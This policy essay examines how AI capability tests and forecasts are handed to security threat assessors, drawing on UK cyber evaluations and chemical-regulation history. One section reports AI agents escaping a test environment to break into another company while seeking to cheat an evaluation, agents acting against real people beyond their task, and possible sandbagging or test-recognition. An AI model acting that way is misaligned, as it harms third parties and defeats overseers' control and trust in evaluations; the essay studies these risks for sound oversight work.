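# Gaps between forecasting AI capabilities and assessing the threats they pose

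## What is a capability forecast, and what is a threat assessment?

Governments use two kinds of work to judge the dangers of AI. Technical researchers measure what AI systems can do and estimate what later systems will be able to do. Security analysts judge who might cause harm, how, and how likely that is. In the UK and the US, separate organisations do most of each job. The researchers therefore have to pass their findings about AI models to the analysts, in a step called the handoff, and the analysts work out what the findings mean for a country's safety.

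A British case from April 2026 began with a test and ended with a ministerial decision. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once.

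AISI's staff got this result after giving the model access to the network and telling it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

On 15 April the British ministers for science and for security sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The ministers cited AISI's test on a simulated network and added that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk and to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme against common attacks. They also asked firms to sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre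 (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend the country's networks. Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom then wrote to operators of essential services, pointing them to the test and the ministers' letter and telling them that Ofcom would be in touch to take stock of their progress.

### Four different products

AISI's 3 out of 10 comes from a **capability evaluation**, a test of what an existing AI system can do under stated conditions. Success is strong evidence that a system has a capability, but failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one, so evaluations can show the least a system can do but not the most. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates this with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. On one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of memory flaw.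 When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first try and all of them when allowed several tries.

A **capability forecast** is an estimate, with stated uncertainty, of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Many forecasts start from a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the horizon for a narrow set of cyber tasks, at 80% success, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months.

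Neither figure is yet a forecast. AISI fitted a curve to past results and stated that the curve "is not a future prediction". To make a forecast from it, a forecaster has to assume that a trend will hold. The result depends a good deal on which trend they choose, so a forecast that gives only one number leaves out most of what a reader needs. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. In a year, a horizon that starts there grows to about 45 minutes if it doubles every eight months, 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months, and 128 minutes if it doubles every four.

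A **threat assessment** is a judgement of who could and would cause harm, by what route, against which defences, and how likely that is. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, is a good example. It draws on classified intelligence as well as academic, industry and open sources, and distinguishes between types of attacker. NCSC expected only highly capable states that had money, good training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial or freely available models, and novices to improve somewhat from a low base. It also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027.

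That last judgement includes a capability forecast. Nobody can estimate how likely automated attacks are without some view of what AI will be able to do, so a threat analyst who isn't given a forecast has to make one, explicitly or implicitly.

NCSC uses "unlikely" as a technical term, defined by its probability yardstick, an official table that ties such words to ranges of probability. Without the table, one reader may take "unlikely" to mean one chance in twenty and another one in three. The table gives writer and reader the same range, lets officials compare judgements from different teams, and makes it possible to check later how often "unlikely" things happened. It doesn't measure how bad an event would be, and judgements that use it can still depend on assumptions. For example, NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, but only on the assumption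 that defences lagged or stayed as they were.

The yardstick also doesn't apply to test scores. Three successes in ten attempts is one model's success rate on one network, measured after AISI's staff had started the attack. Reading it as a 30% chance of something happening to a real company confuses an evaluation with an assessment.

The **decision** is what somebody with authority then does. It depends on evidence, costs and duties, and a minister can reasonably act against an unlikely threat when the remedy is cheap. The April letter is an example, since Kendall and Jarvis recommended the same precautions that firms should take against ordinary cyber attacks. They cited AISI for evidence and NCSC for guidance but no threat assessment, though they may have had classified ones. Meanwhile, NCSC's head, Richard Horne, discussed the threat in a Sky News interview that Radio Royal reposted. He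 called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and urged organisations to improve their defences. He did not currently consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more weaknesses but not finding new kinds of attack.

### The parts of a threat

Security analysts usually break a threat into capability, intent, opportunity, vulnerability and consequence. Some use "threat" only for the first three and call the full set "risk". The breakdown is useful because serious harm normally requires all five. For example, a gang with an excellent hacking tool can't use it against targets that have fixed every flaw it exploits.

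| Component | The analyst's question | What AISI's April test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the attacker carry out the attack? | Direct evidence about the model, on a small and undefended network |
| Intent | Does anyone want to do it? | Nothing |
| Opportunity | Can the attacker obtain the model and reach the target? | Nothing, since AISI's staff supplied both |
| Vulnerability | How weak are the target's defences? | How the model fares against weaknesses that AISI built in, but not how common they are in real networks |
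| Consequence | How much damage would follow? | Very little, since the network was a simulation |

Even the capability row needs care, because a model's capability is different from an attacker's. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's capability to a ladder. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access. AI adds some of the missing rungs, and the harm becomes feasible only when the ladder is high enough. A threat assessment therefore depends on uplift, which is how much the AI system improves an actor's ability to cause harm compared with the tools the actor already has.

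Capability forecasts and threat assessments can diverge widely in biology. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The models' written instructions could not replace hands-on skill.

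Evidence of what attackers intend and whether they use AI has to come from observing them, because testing a model cannot establish either. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and "highly likely" to increase the speed and scale at which they work. Incident reports show whether they are using it. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on 3 November that software companies were finding surging numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks climb since September. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability.

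Testers can cover more of the table by designing other tests. AISI measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best ones, and that bears directly on opportunity. It has also built harder targets, including a better-secured simulated network in which it planted no route for models to find. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into that network. NCSC published its own judgement the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise a proportion of real British company networks, and expected similar abilities to reach open models during 2027. It also thought defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. To make these judgements from the test, NCSC needed to know how well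 British companies defend themselves, which AISI's simulation could not measure.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that 85.6% of AI evaluations look at model capabilities, 5.3% at how people interact with the systems, and 9.1% at wider effects on society. CREST argues that capability tests need to be combined with intelligence-led study of malicious actors.

### When nobody intends the harm

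The breakdown assumes an attacker who wants something, so it fits badly when the danger is an AI system that acts without instruction. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS recounts that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. People had set the task, but nobody had intended the attack. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at AISI in which agents with internet access went beyond the remit of their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations.

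Analysts can infer a hostile state's intent from its interests, past conduct and communications, but they have no such record for an AI system. Barnett and Thiergart instead discuss "propensities", the objectives or drives a system might develop during training, and see no reliable way to measure them. Evaluators can stage situations in which a system could misbehave undetected. Misbehaviour in these tests is informative, but good behaviour may only mean that the system recognised the test. A system might also underperform deliberately, which would make the evidence about its capabilities unreliable too.

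The other components also change when an AI system acts for itself. To assess misuse by people, evaluators need only find the abilities that a human attacker could draw out of a model, but a system acting for itself might use abilities that evaluators never managed to elicit. Its opportunity depends on which permissions the developer has granted, and in the Hugging Face case the models started out on their developer's own machines. Developers and testers therefore hold most of the useful evidence about this kind of threat, and secret intelligence about foreign governments or criminals adds little. British ministers have begun to treat it as a security matter. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight, among the risks that a planned cyber law might cover.

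### Who does which job

AISI tests the capabilities of AI models for the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests them for the American government. Independent groups do much of the work on capability trends. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software tasks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs benchmarks and tracks how fast AI is advancing.

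On the threat side, the NCSC assesses dangers to British networks. Intelligence agencies study what particular states and groups can do and want to do. Officials who compile national risk registers compare AI-related dangers with floods, pandemics and other emergencies governments must plan for.

These roles overlap. AISI's report on Mythos Preview included security advice for organisations, which is closer to NCSC's work, and NCSC helped to design the network that AISI used in December. NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends to 2028, so its analysts must form a view on future capabilities. CSIS would like CAISI to coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, which would take CAISI well into threat assessment.

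Three failures can occur as findings move between these bodies. First, people may report a result without its test conditions, so that readers mistake success against an undefended simulation for success against companies. Second, analysts' judgements may fall behind as AI systems improve. Third, the forecaster and the analyst may both add a margin for the same uncertainty, or each may leave it to the other, so that it is counted twice or not at all.

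## Why keep the two jobs apart?

There are good reasons to keep testers and threat analysts in separate organisations. Findings can lose their meaning when testers pass them to analysts, and putting both groups in one organisation is an obvious remedy, but those reasons weigh against it.

The two jobs need different skills. A tester has to design realistic tasks, get the best performance a model can give, and tell a real improvement from noise. A threat analyst has to weigh reports from secret sources and judge what a government or a criminal gang wants. Few people do both well, and someone from one field who ran a combined body would struggle to judge the quality of work in the other.

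The two groups also treat information differently. NCSC's analysts have to protect secret sources, while testers gain from publishing because outside researchers can then find errors and repeat the work. If AISI's staff worked inside GCHQ, GCHQ's secrecy rules might come to cover methods and results that aren't sensitive, and academics without security clearance could not easily help.

Testers often need an AI company's model before its release, along with technical details the company hides from competitors. The company may share these more readily with a scientific institute than with an intelligence agency, particularly a foreign one. How much this matters is hard to judge, and some companies might prefer an agency with a long record of keeping secrets.

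Bias is the most serious worry. A body that both measures and judges can shape its measurements to suit the conclusion it wants, even if nobody is dishonest. Testers choose which tasks to include, how many attempts to allow and when to stop looking for better performance. If their organisation has already told ministers that a threat is grave, they may check a reassuring result much more carefully than an alarming one. Outsiders who suspect this will discount the results even when the testers did nothing wrong.

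AI developers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Most developers of the most advanced models keep their assessment teams apart from the teams that build the models, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some may also keep assessors apart from whoever makes the final decision, so that project pressures don't affect them directly. Assessors can also write down their methods and scoring rules before they begin, which requires no reorganisation.

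### The American debate over chemicals

Decades ago, governments argued at length about a similar separation in the regulation of chemicals and food. By the early 1980s, critics were challenging American agencies' decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and many other substances. They said that regulators who wanted to restrict a substance skewed their estimates of its risk, and that agencies, expecting to defend every decision in court, overstated the risks of whatever they regulated and understated the rest. In 1980 Representative William Wampler proposed a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, whose answers to disputed scientific questions would bind the agencies. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a study that Congress requested from the National Research Council, describes these complaints and proposals.

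*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the National Research Council study known as the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment, which describes how a hazard could affect people's health, from risk management, which is the choice of what to do about it. That choice also depends on cost, feasibility and politics.

The first proposal in the National Academies' *Recommendations* was that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two jobs. If people even suspect that cost or politics affected the science, they stop trusting the assessment, and the decision may lose legitimacy too.

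But the committee opposed moving assessors out of the agencies. It compared several arrangements and found no clear evidence that managers influenced assessments less where the two staffs were more separate. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the committee had little data and relied heavily on its members' own experience. Its other reasons for opposing the move don't depend on the comparison.

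One reason against splitting the work between organisations was that assessors and managers need to talk. An assessor can't estimate how far a new rule would reduce people's exposure without knowing which rules are under consideration. A manager needs to hear from the assessor how good the evidence is, how uncertain the result is, and how much it would change under other assumptions. The committee thought that separation would inhibit these conversations, cause delays and let the two sides' priorities diverge. It had seen such problems where different organisations shared the work. For example, Congress had expected the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health to supply the science for workplace limits set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA later began making its own assessments, partly because a court told it to review all the studies itself.

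Separation also does not remove policy from the science. Suppose a chemical gives mice tumours at high doses. To estimate the risk to people at low doses, an assessor has to choose a mathematical model, and the data may not show which model is right. Choosing the more cautious one is partly a policy decision. If the assessors move to a new body, they still have to make this decision, and the new body has to answer for it politically.

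The Food and Drug Administration had already tried handing a dispute to outsiders, when a board of three independent scientists heard the evidence on aspartame, an artificial sweetener. The process took more than a year, and the parties argued at length over who should sit on the board and how it should work. The board concluded that the agency should not approve aspartame, but the agency's commissioner rejected that conclusion and questioned the board's scientific reasoning. This is only one case, but it suggests that an independent panel doesn't necessarily end an argument.

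In the committee's view, the basic problem was missing data, which no reorganisation would supply. It proposed other safeguards:

- Before deciding, an agency should write a full assessment that shows which parts rest on evidence and which on assumptions.
- Independent scientists should review the assessment before the agency announces a plan, but without the power to overrule it.
- Agencies should follow common guidelines on what to assume when data run out.

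The committee also liked temporary joint teams. Government scientists had written a single assessment of formaldehyde for four agencies, and other scientists accepted it. The agencies did not then regulate formaldehyde in the same way, but the committee saw nothing wrong with that because the agencies had different duties.

### Second thoughts about the distinction

By 1996 a later committee thought people had taken the distinction too far. Its National Academies report, *Understanding Risk*, argued that scientists could get the science right and still answer the wrong question. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just spent $6 million reassessing the health risks of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, largely to settle how strongly it causes cancer. Officials were likely to use the result in decisions about waste incinerators and polluted sites, where dioxin was one of many chemicals and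 cancer was one of many concerns. Local people might care more about whether it was fair to give their town another toxic site.

The committee still thought the distinction useful for protecting scientists from political pressure, and for keeping the size of a risk separate from the cost of reducing it. But it wanted officials and affected citizens to help choose the questions at the start, and to stay involved as answers came in.

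The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008; final version 2009) went further, calling it a misinterpretation of the Red Book to shield assessors from the decisions their work would support. It recommended that the EPA first list the options for reducing a hazard, then design an assessment that could show which option was better. Assessors who don't know what decision their work will support may not know when to stop. According to the National Academies' summary, some major assessments took more than ten years. The EPA had been working on its assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010.

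The National Academies' *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making* proposed that a team of senior officials tell assessors what problem the agency was trying to solve, and that assessors and managers be trained in each other's work. It kept one firm rule from 1983, that managers' preferences must not influence how assessors carry out the analysis.

### Europe after BSE

European governments adopted the kind of institutional separation that the Red Book committee had advised against. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance about beef, British ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 2000, a public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded that the government had sincerely believed the risk was remote and had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance, meant to prevent an overreaction, had been a mistake.

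The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)179* (2018) recounts how food crises undermined public confidence in Europe's safety rules. In response, a 2002 law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks and left the Commission to manage them. The Commission called this separation the law's biggest innovation. barfblog's *EU vs North America uses of risk analysis* (2014) includes EFSA's explanation that the separation was meant to clarify the distinction between science and politics.

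Reviews of the arrangement have been fairly favourable, though they can't isolate the effect of the separation. Lexgo's *European Commission assesses adequacy of General Food Law in food and feed industry* summarises an official evaluation that found food safety had improved since the law, mainly through its risk-analysis principle. That principle covers how officials manage and communicate risks as well as who assesses them, and nobody can observe how food safety would have changed without the separation.

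The evaluation also found faults. *General Food Law Regulation still fit for purpose*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, mentions trouble recruiting experts to EFSA's panels. EFSA is a legally separate scientific body, but the summary also reports a public perception that it lacked transparency and independence, which the summary attributes to strict rules protecting companies' confidential information.

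Speed is another complaint. FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025) reported that EFSA was struggling to deliver assessments on time. Food manufacturers, who have an interest in quick approvals, said the delays put them at a disadvantage, and EFSA agreed that it had to work faster. But slow assessments alone aren't evidence against separating the two jobs, since the EPA didn't separate them and still spent decades on trichloroethylene.

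The Commission has since begun another evaluation, covering 2017 to 2024, with a public consultation. Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025) reports that respondents rated EFSA's expertise highest on biological hazards and contaminants. The consultation drew only 188 responses, 59 of them from industry, so they are weak evidence about public trust.

### Three boundaries

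Before applying any of this to AI, it helps to identify which boundary people were arguing about. Findings about AI cross three boundaries on the way from a laboratory to a minister, and each has a rough equivalent in chemical regulation.

| Boundary | In AI | In chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement to forecast | From test results to what later models will be able to do | From high doses in animals to low doses in people |
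| Forecast to threat judgement | From what models will be able to do to who could and would cause harm with them | From how toxic a substance is to how many people will fall ill |
| Threat judgement to decision | From the likelihood of harm to advice, spending or law | From expected illness to a limit or a ban |

The Red Book committee and the European reformers both argued about the boundary between judging a risk and deciding what to do about it. Everything before the decision counts as risk assessment, including estimates of how many people a substance will harm. On the European model, AISI and NCSC would therefore both be doing risk assessment when they test models and judge threats, and ministers would decide what to do.

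This weakens the analogy as an argument for separating forecasters from threat analysts. Europe's separation protects scientific findings from people who have to consider costs, trade and votes, which threat analysts aren't supposed to weigh. Whether criminals will use AI to break into hospitals by 2028 is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it confidently, and both forecasters and analysts have reason to want the right answer. A narrower concern about bias still applies, since any organisation may be tempted to defend its earlier claims or whatever supports its budget.

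The American committees' arguments for contact apply better to AI, and are probably stronger there than for chemicals. With chemicals, one team can estimate the risk at a given dose and another can estimate the dose people receive, because dose gives them a common unit. The EPA divided the work this way for six air pollutants in 1980, when its own scientists estimated how harmful each substance was and private contractors estimated exposure. Even then, a review panel complained that the documents gave too little detail to judge the underlying studies, and that the conclusions didn't reflect the quality of the data.

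AI has no equivalent of dose, so an analyst can't multiply a model's test score by the number of hostile groups. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a risk estimate also needs evidence about the attackers. Testers need information from threat analysts too, because developers use threat scenarios, worked out with experts, to decide which tests to run. Testers who never speak to threat analysts could easily repeat the dioxin mistake by carefully answering a question of little use. Delay is also a bigger problem in AI, because a chemical's toxicity doesn't change during ten years of study, while a test of an AI model can be out of date within months.

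AI testing also involves policy choices. Testers often don't know how much time, money and skilled help a determined attacker would put into getting the most out of a model, so they have to decide how much to assume. As with the mouse tumours, testers in a separate organisation would still have to make that choice.

The better reasons for keeping AI testers out of intelligence agencies are secrecy and the trust of AI companies. The debates over chemicals and food offer little guidance on either, though the European Food Safety Authority's experience suggests that separation may not make testers look open. Even an independent scientific institute can look secretive if it has to protect companies' confidential data, and AI testers handle a good deal of such data.

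Separating measurement from forecasting is useful mainly because it allows independent checks on the forecasts. When testers publish their results and test conditions, groups such as METR and Epoch AI can make their own forecasts, and governments do not have to rely on one body's choice of which trend to extrapolate.

The most useful precedent for forecasters and threat analysts may be a rule in the National Research Council's 2009 report. Under that rule, both sides can frame the questions, but the users' preferences must stay out of the analysis. NCSC helped design the network for AISI's December test, which is consistent with the rule if NCSC had no say in how AISI scored the result.

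## What meaning is lost when findings change hands?

Testers have to shorten their results for threat analysts, and analysts have to shorten them again to brief a minister. Each time, someone decides what the next reader doesn't need. In May 2026 AISI published a finding with a long list of conditions, and in September a minister reported it to Parliament in one sentence.

### One finding and its conditions

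The first of the finding's two parts was a set of time horizons for hacking tasks. AISI explained that one of them means Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed up to 2.5 million tokens, should succeed in four out of five attempts at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a cap on them limits how long it can work on a problem.

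The second part came from two simulated company networks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview took over the 32-step network from the April test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Each condition affects how well these results indicate real danger:

| Test | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | The model must succeed 80% of the time | Understates the danger from attackers who can keep trying |
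| Time horizons | 2.5 million tokens per task | Understates it, since attackers can pay for more |
| Time horizons | Simple supporting software | Understates it |
| Time horizons | Narrow suite of self-contained exercises | Overstates it if readers take the exercises for whole attacks |
| Time horizons | AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest | Could do either |
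| Time horizons | Only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours | Probably understates it for the best models, which solved nearly all of them |
| Networks | The attacker starts inside the network | Overstates it |
| Networks | No defenders or defensive software | Overstates it |
| Networks | No penalty for setting off alarms | Overstates it |
| Networks | Small networks | Overstates the danger to large organisations |
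| Networks | At most 100 million tokens per attempt | Understates it, since results were still improving at that limit |
| Networks | Ten attempts on each network | Could do either |

Some of these conditions interact. An attacker who loses little by failing doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But in a defended network, a failed attempt may alert someone, and the attacker may not get all five. Repeated attempts are most useful against undefended networks like the one AISI simulated.

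Keeping the token cap fixed lets AISI compare models from different years, which somebody studying growth in capabilities needs to do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. But somebody who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do today needs the results without the cap.

Errors in the estimated task times also matter more for some uses than others. If AISI's estimates of how long experts take were all double the true times, the 16-minute horizon would really be eight minutes, but the growth rate wouldn't change, because every model's horizon would halve. The growth rate would be wrong only if the estimates were worse for long tasks than for short ones, or the other way round. That is possible, since AISI had few human timings for its longest tasks.

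The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer version would do at least this much better about 18% of the time even if the two were equally good. Cooling Tower is further evidence of improvement, because the April version never finished it. Both versions have the same name, so a reader who hears only that "Mythos Preview" succeeded can't tell which result is meant.

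Because defenders were missing, the result is a poor guide to attacks on a bank with a good security team, but a better one to attacks on a company that neglects basic security. Attackers do find such companies. Martin reported that the attackers behind the autumn's AI-assisted incidents used widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Test conditions can also change between reports. AISI used to give its agents internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. After the August incident report, AISI tightened controls on that access. The precaution was sensible, but some later tests may understate what an attacker with full internet access could achieve. Analysts need to know about the change when they compare results from before and after it.

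### What the minister told Parliament

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, reported the finding to both Houses of Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September (Narayan, 2026). Narayan wrote that the length of cyber tasks models could "reliably complete" had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

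Narayan kept the source, the month of publication, the period and what was growing, but wrote "reliably" for the 80% success rate and "five months" for AISI's estimate of 4.7 months. Narayan did not mention the token cap, the simple software, the narrow suite, the partly estimated timings or the shortage of long tasks. Narayan also left out the results on the simulated networks, so nobody could mistake them for attacks on real companies.

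This was more precise than the ministers' letter to business leaders in April, in which they wrote that the models' "capabilities" were doubling. Task length can be measured in minutes, but a capability has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what doubling one would mean.

The missing conditions would not have reversed the message for MPs and peers, because AISI had found the direction and rapid growth to be consistent across models, methods and independent data. AISI's finding was also background in Narayan's statement, and readers mainly needed to know that the models were improving over months rather than years. Three days earlier, the science committee had asked the minister for an update on recent AI developments. Its letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), began with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. Most of Narayan's statement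 was about incidents of this kind and the government's response, which included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

Two omissions are harder to defend. Narayan left out the starting point, so readers could not tell whether capability was doubling from something closer to 16 minutes or 16 hours, which would have very different consequences. Narayan also left out AISI's warning that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. An MP could easily take "cyber tasks" to mean cyber attacks. One more sentence would have prevented this: "These were self-contained exercises, and they do not show how models would fare against a defended network."

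There was room for it. Narayan explained at some length that all of the summer's incidents arose in testing or development and that developers had sometimes reduced the models' safeguards on purpose.

The sentence would tell a hospital's head of security almost nothing about how long an AI-assisted attacker would take to get through the hospital's defences. An NCSC analyst who based a threat assessment on it would have to guess most of the conditions in the table. Both should use AISI's own account instead.

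### When a curve becomes a level

Testers often summarize their results as a level. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, explains one way to do this. Irregular sorts its tests by difficulty, has a model attempt each test several times, and plots the model's success rate at each difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100% for easy tasks and falls towards zero for the hardest. Irregular picks a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its curve falls to that rate.

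Two invented models show what the level leaves out:

| Difficulty | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |

Both curves cross the 10% line between difficulties 4 and 5, so both models get level 4. But Model A nearly always succeeds at difficulty 4, while Model B fails seven times out of eight. If Irregular had drawn the line at 50%, Model A would still be at level 4 and Model B would be at level 2. Whether the models look equally dangerous therefore depends on where the line is drawn, and a reader who sees only the level may not know where that was.

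Results close to the 10% threshold are also unstable. Suppose testers give Model B 50 attempts at difficulty 4, and its true success rate is 12%. It would score below 10% by chance about 27% of the time, and the testers would then put it a level lower.

Even more meaning can be lost at the next step, when Irregular compares levels with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could happen. An attack might require several capabilities, each at some minimum level, and Irregular treats a system as posing the risk if it meets all the minimums for at least one route. Suppose a route has three steps, each with a minimum success rate of 10%. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each one 10% of the time completes the route once in a thousand attempts, while a model that succeeds at each one 80% of the time completes it in 51% of attempts. Both meet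 the minimums. A skilled human could also take over the weakest step, which would make the first model much more useful than its one-in-a-thousand success rate suggests.

Irregular acknowledges that nuance is lost, but argues that decision-makers often need a single number. This is a fair defence, because a company must either release a model or not, and a threshold it sets beforehand is harder to change when a result is inconvenient. But a threat analyst estimating how likely an attack is to succeed needs the curve, which testers can send along with the number.

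Models that share a label can perform quite differently, as the results AISI published in December from its better-secured network show. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said this supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. That difference matters to a defender who might notice an intruder on the second day. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results do not describe what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

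### What does "unlikely" mean?

Threat analysts lose information in a similar way when they turn a probability into a word. A scale that matches words to probabilities limits the loss, but only if the writer and the reader use the same one. British analysts use a table that government assessment bodies share, and American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for intelligence analysis.

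| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

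The American "unlikely" covers a range two and a half times as wide as the British one. If analysts in both countries put the chance of an attack at 42%, the American would call it "unlikely" and the Briton would call it a "realistic possibility". A minister who read both reports might think the two countries disagreed. The British table also has gaps, such as the one between 35% and 40%, so an analyst whose estimate is 37% has to raise or lower it to fit a term.

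Even within Britain, the official meaning of "unlikely" can surprise people. NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 meant a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, which many people would find worrying. In its 2026 annual review, NCSC also wrote that AI was "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. If NCSC applied the yardstick there too, it was allowing at least a 25% chance of a fundamental change, which few readers would guess.

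The problem is worse when officials who aren't intelligence analysts use the same words. Narayan told Parliament that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. On the yardstick, that means a probability of at least 95%, but ministers also use the phrase in its ordinary sense, and Narayan didn't say which sense applied.

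David Budescu and other psychologists have tested how people interpret words like "very likely" in reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The IPCC used "very likely" for a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In an experiment that Budescu, Broomell and Por published in 2009, people read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probabilities they thought the IPCC meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had its table of definitions. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

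The participants were members of the public, and a minister who reads intelligence reports every week may do better. If officials make the same mistake, though, they will take strong warnings too lightly and worry too much about remote risks. For example, NCSC wrote in 2025 that the spread of AI tools would "highly likely" give more states and other groups the ability to break into networks. It meant an 80–90% chance, but a reader like those in the experiments would probably assume a lower one. Printing the range beside the word takes very little space, and the experiments suggest it helps more than a table elsewhere in the report.

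### A test score is not uplift

The most serious misreading is to treat a model's score as a measure of uplift. A model could answer every question on a biology exam and provide no uplift, because its users could have found the same answers online or couldn't put them into practice. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

By mid-2025, the leading AI models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether these models would help beginners with the practical skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI.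 The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

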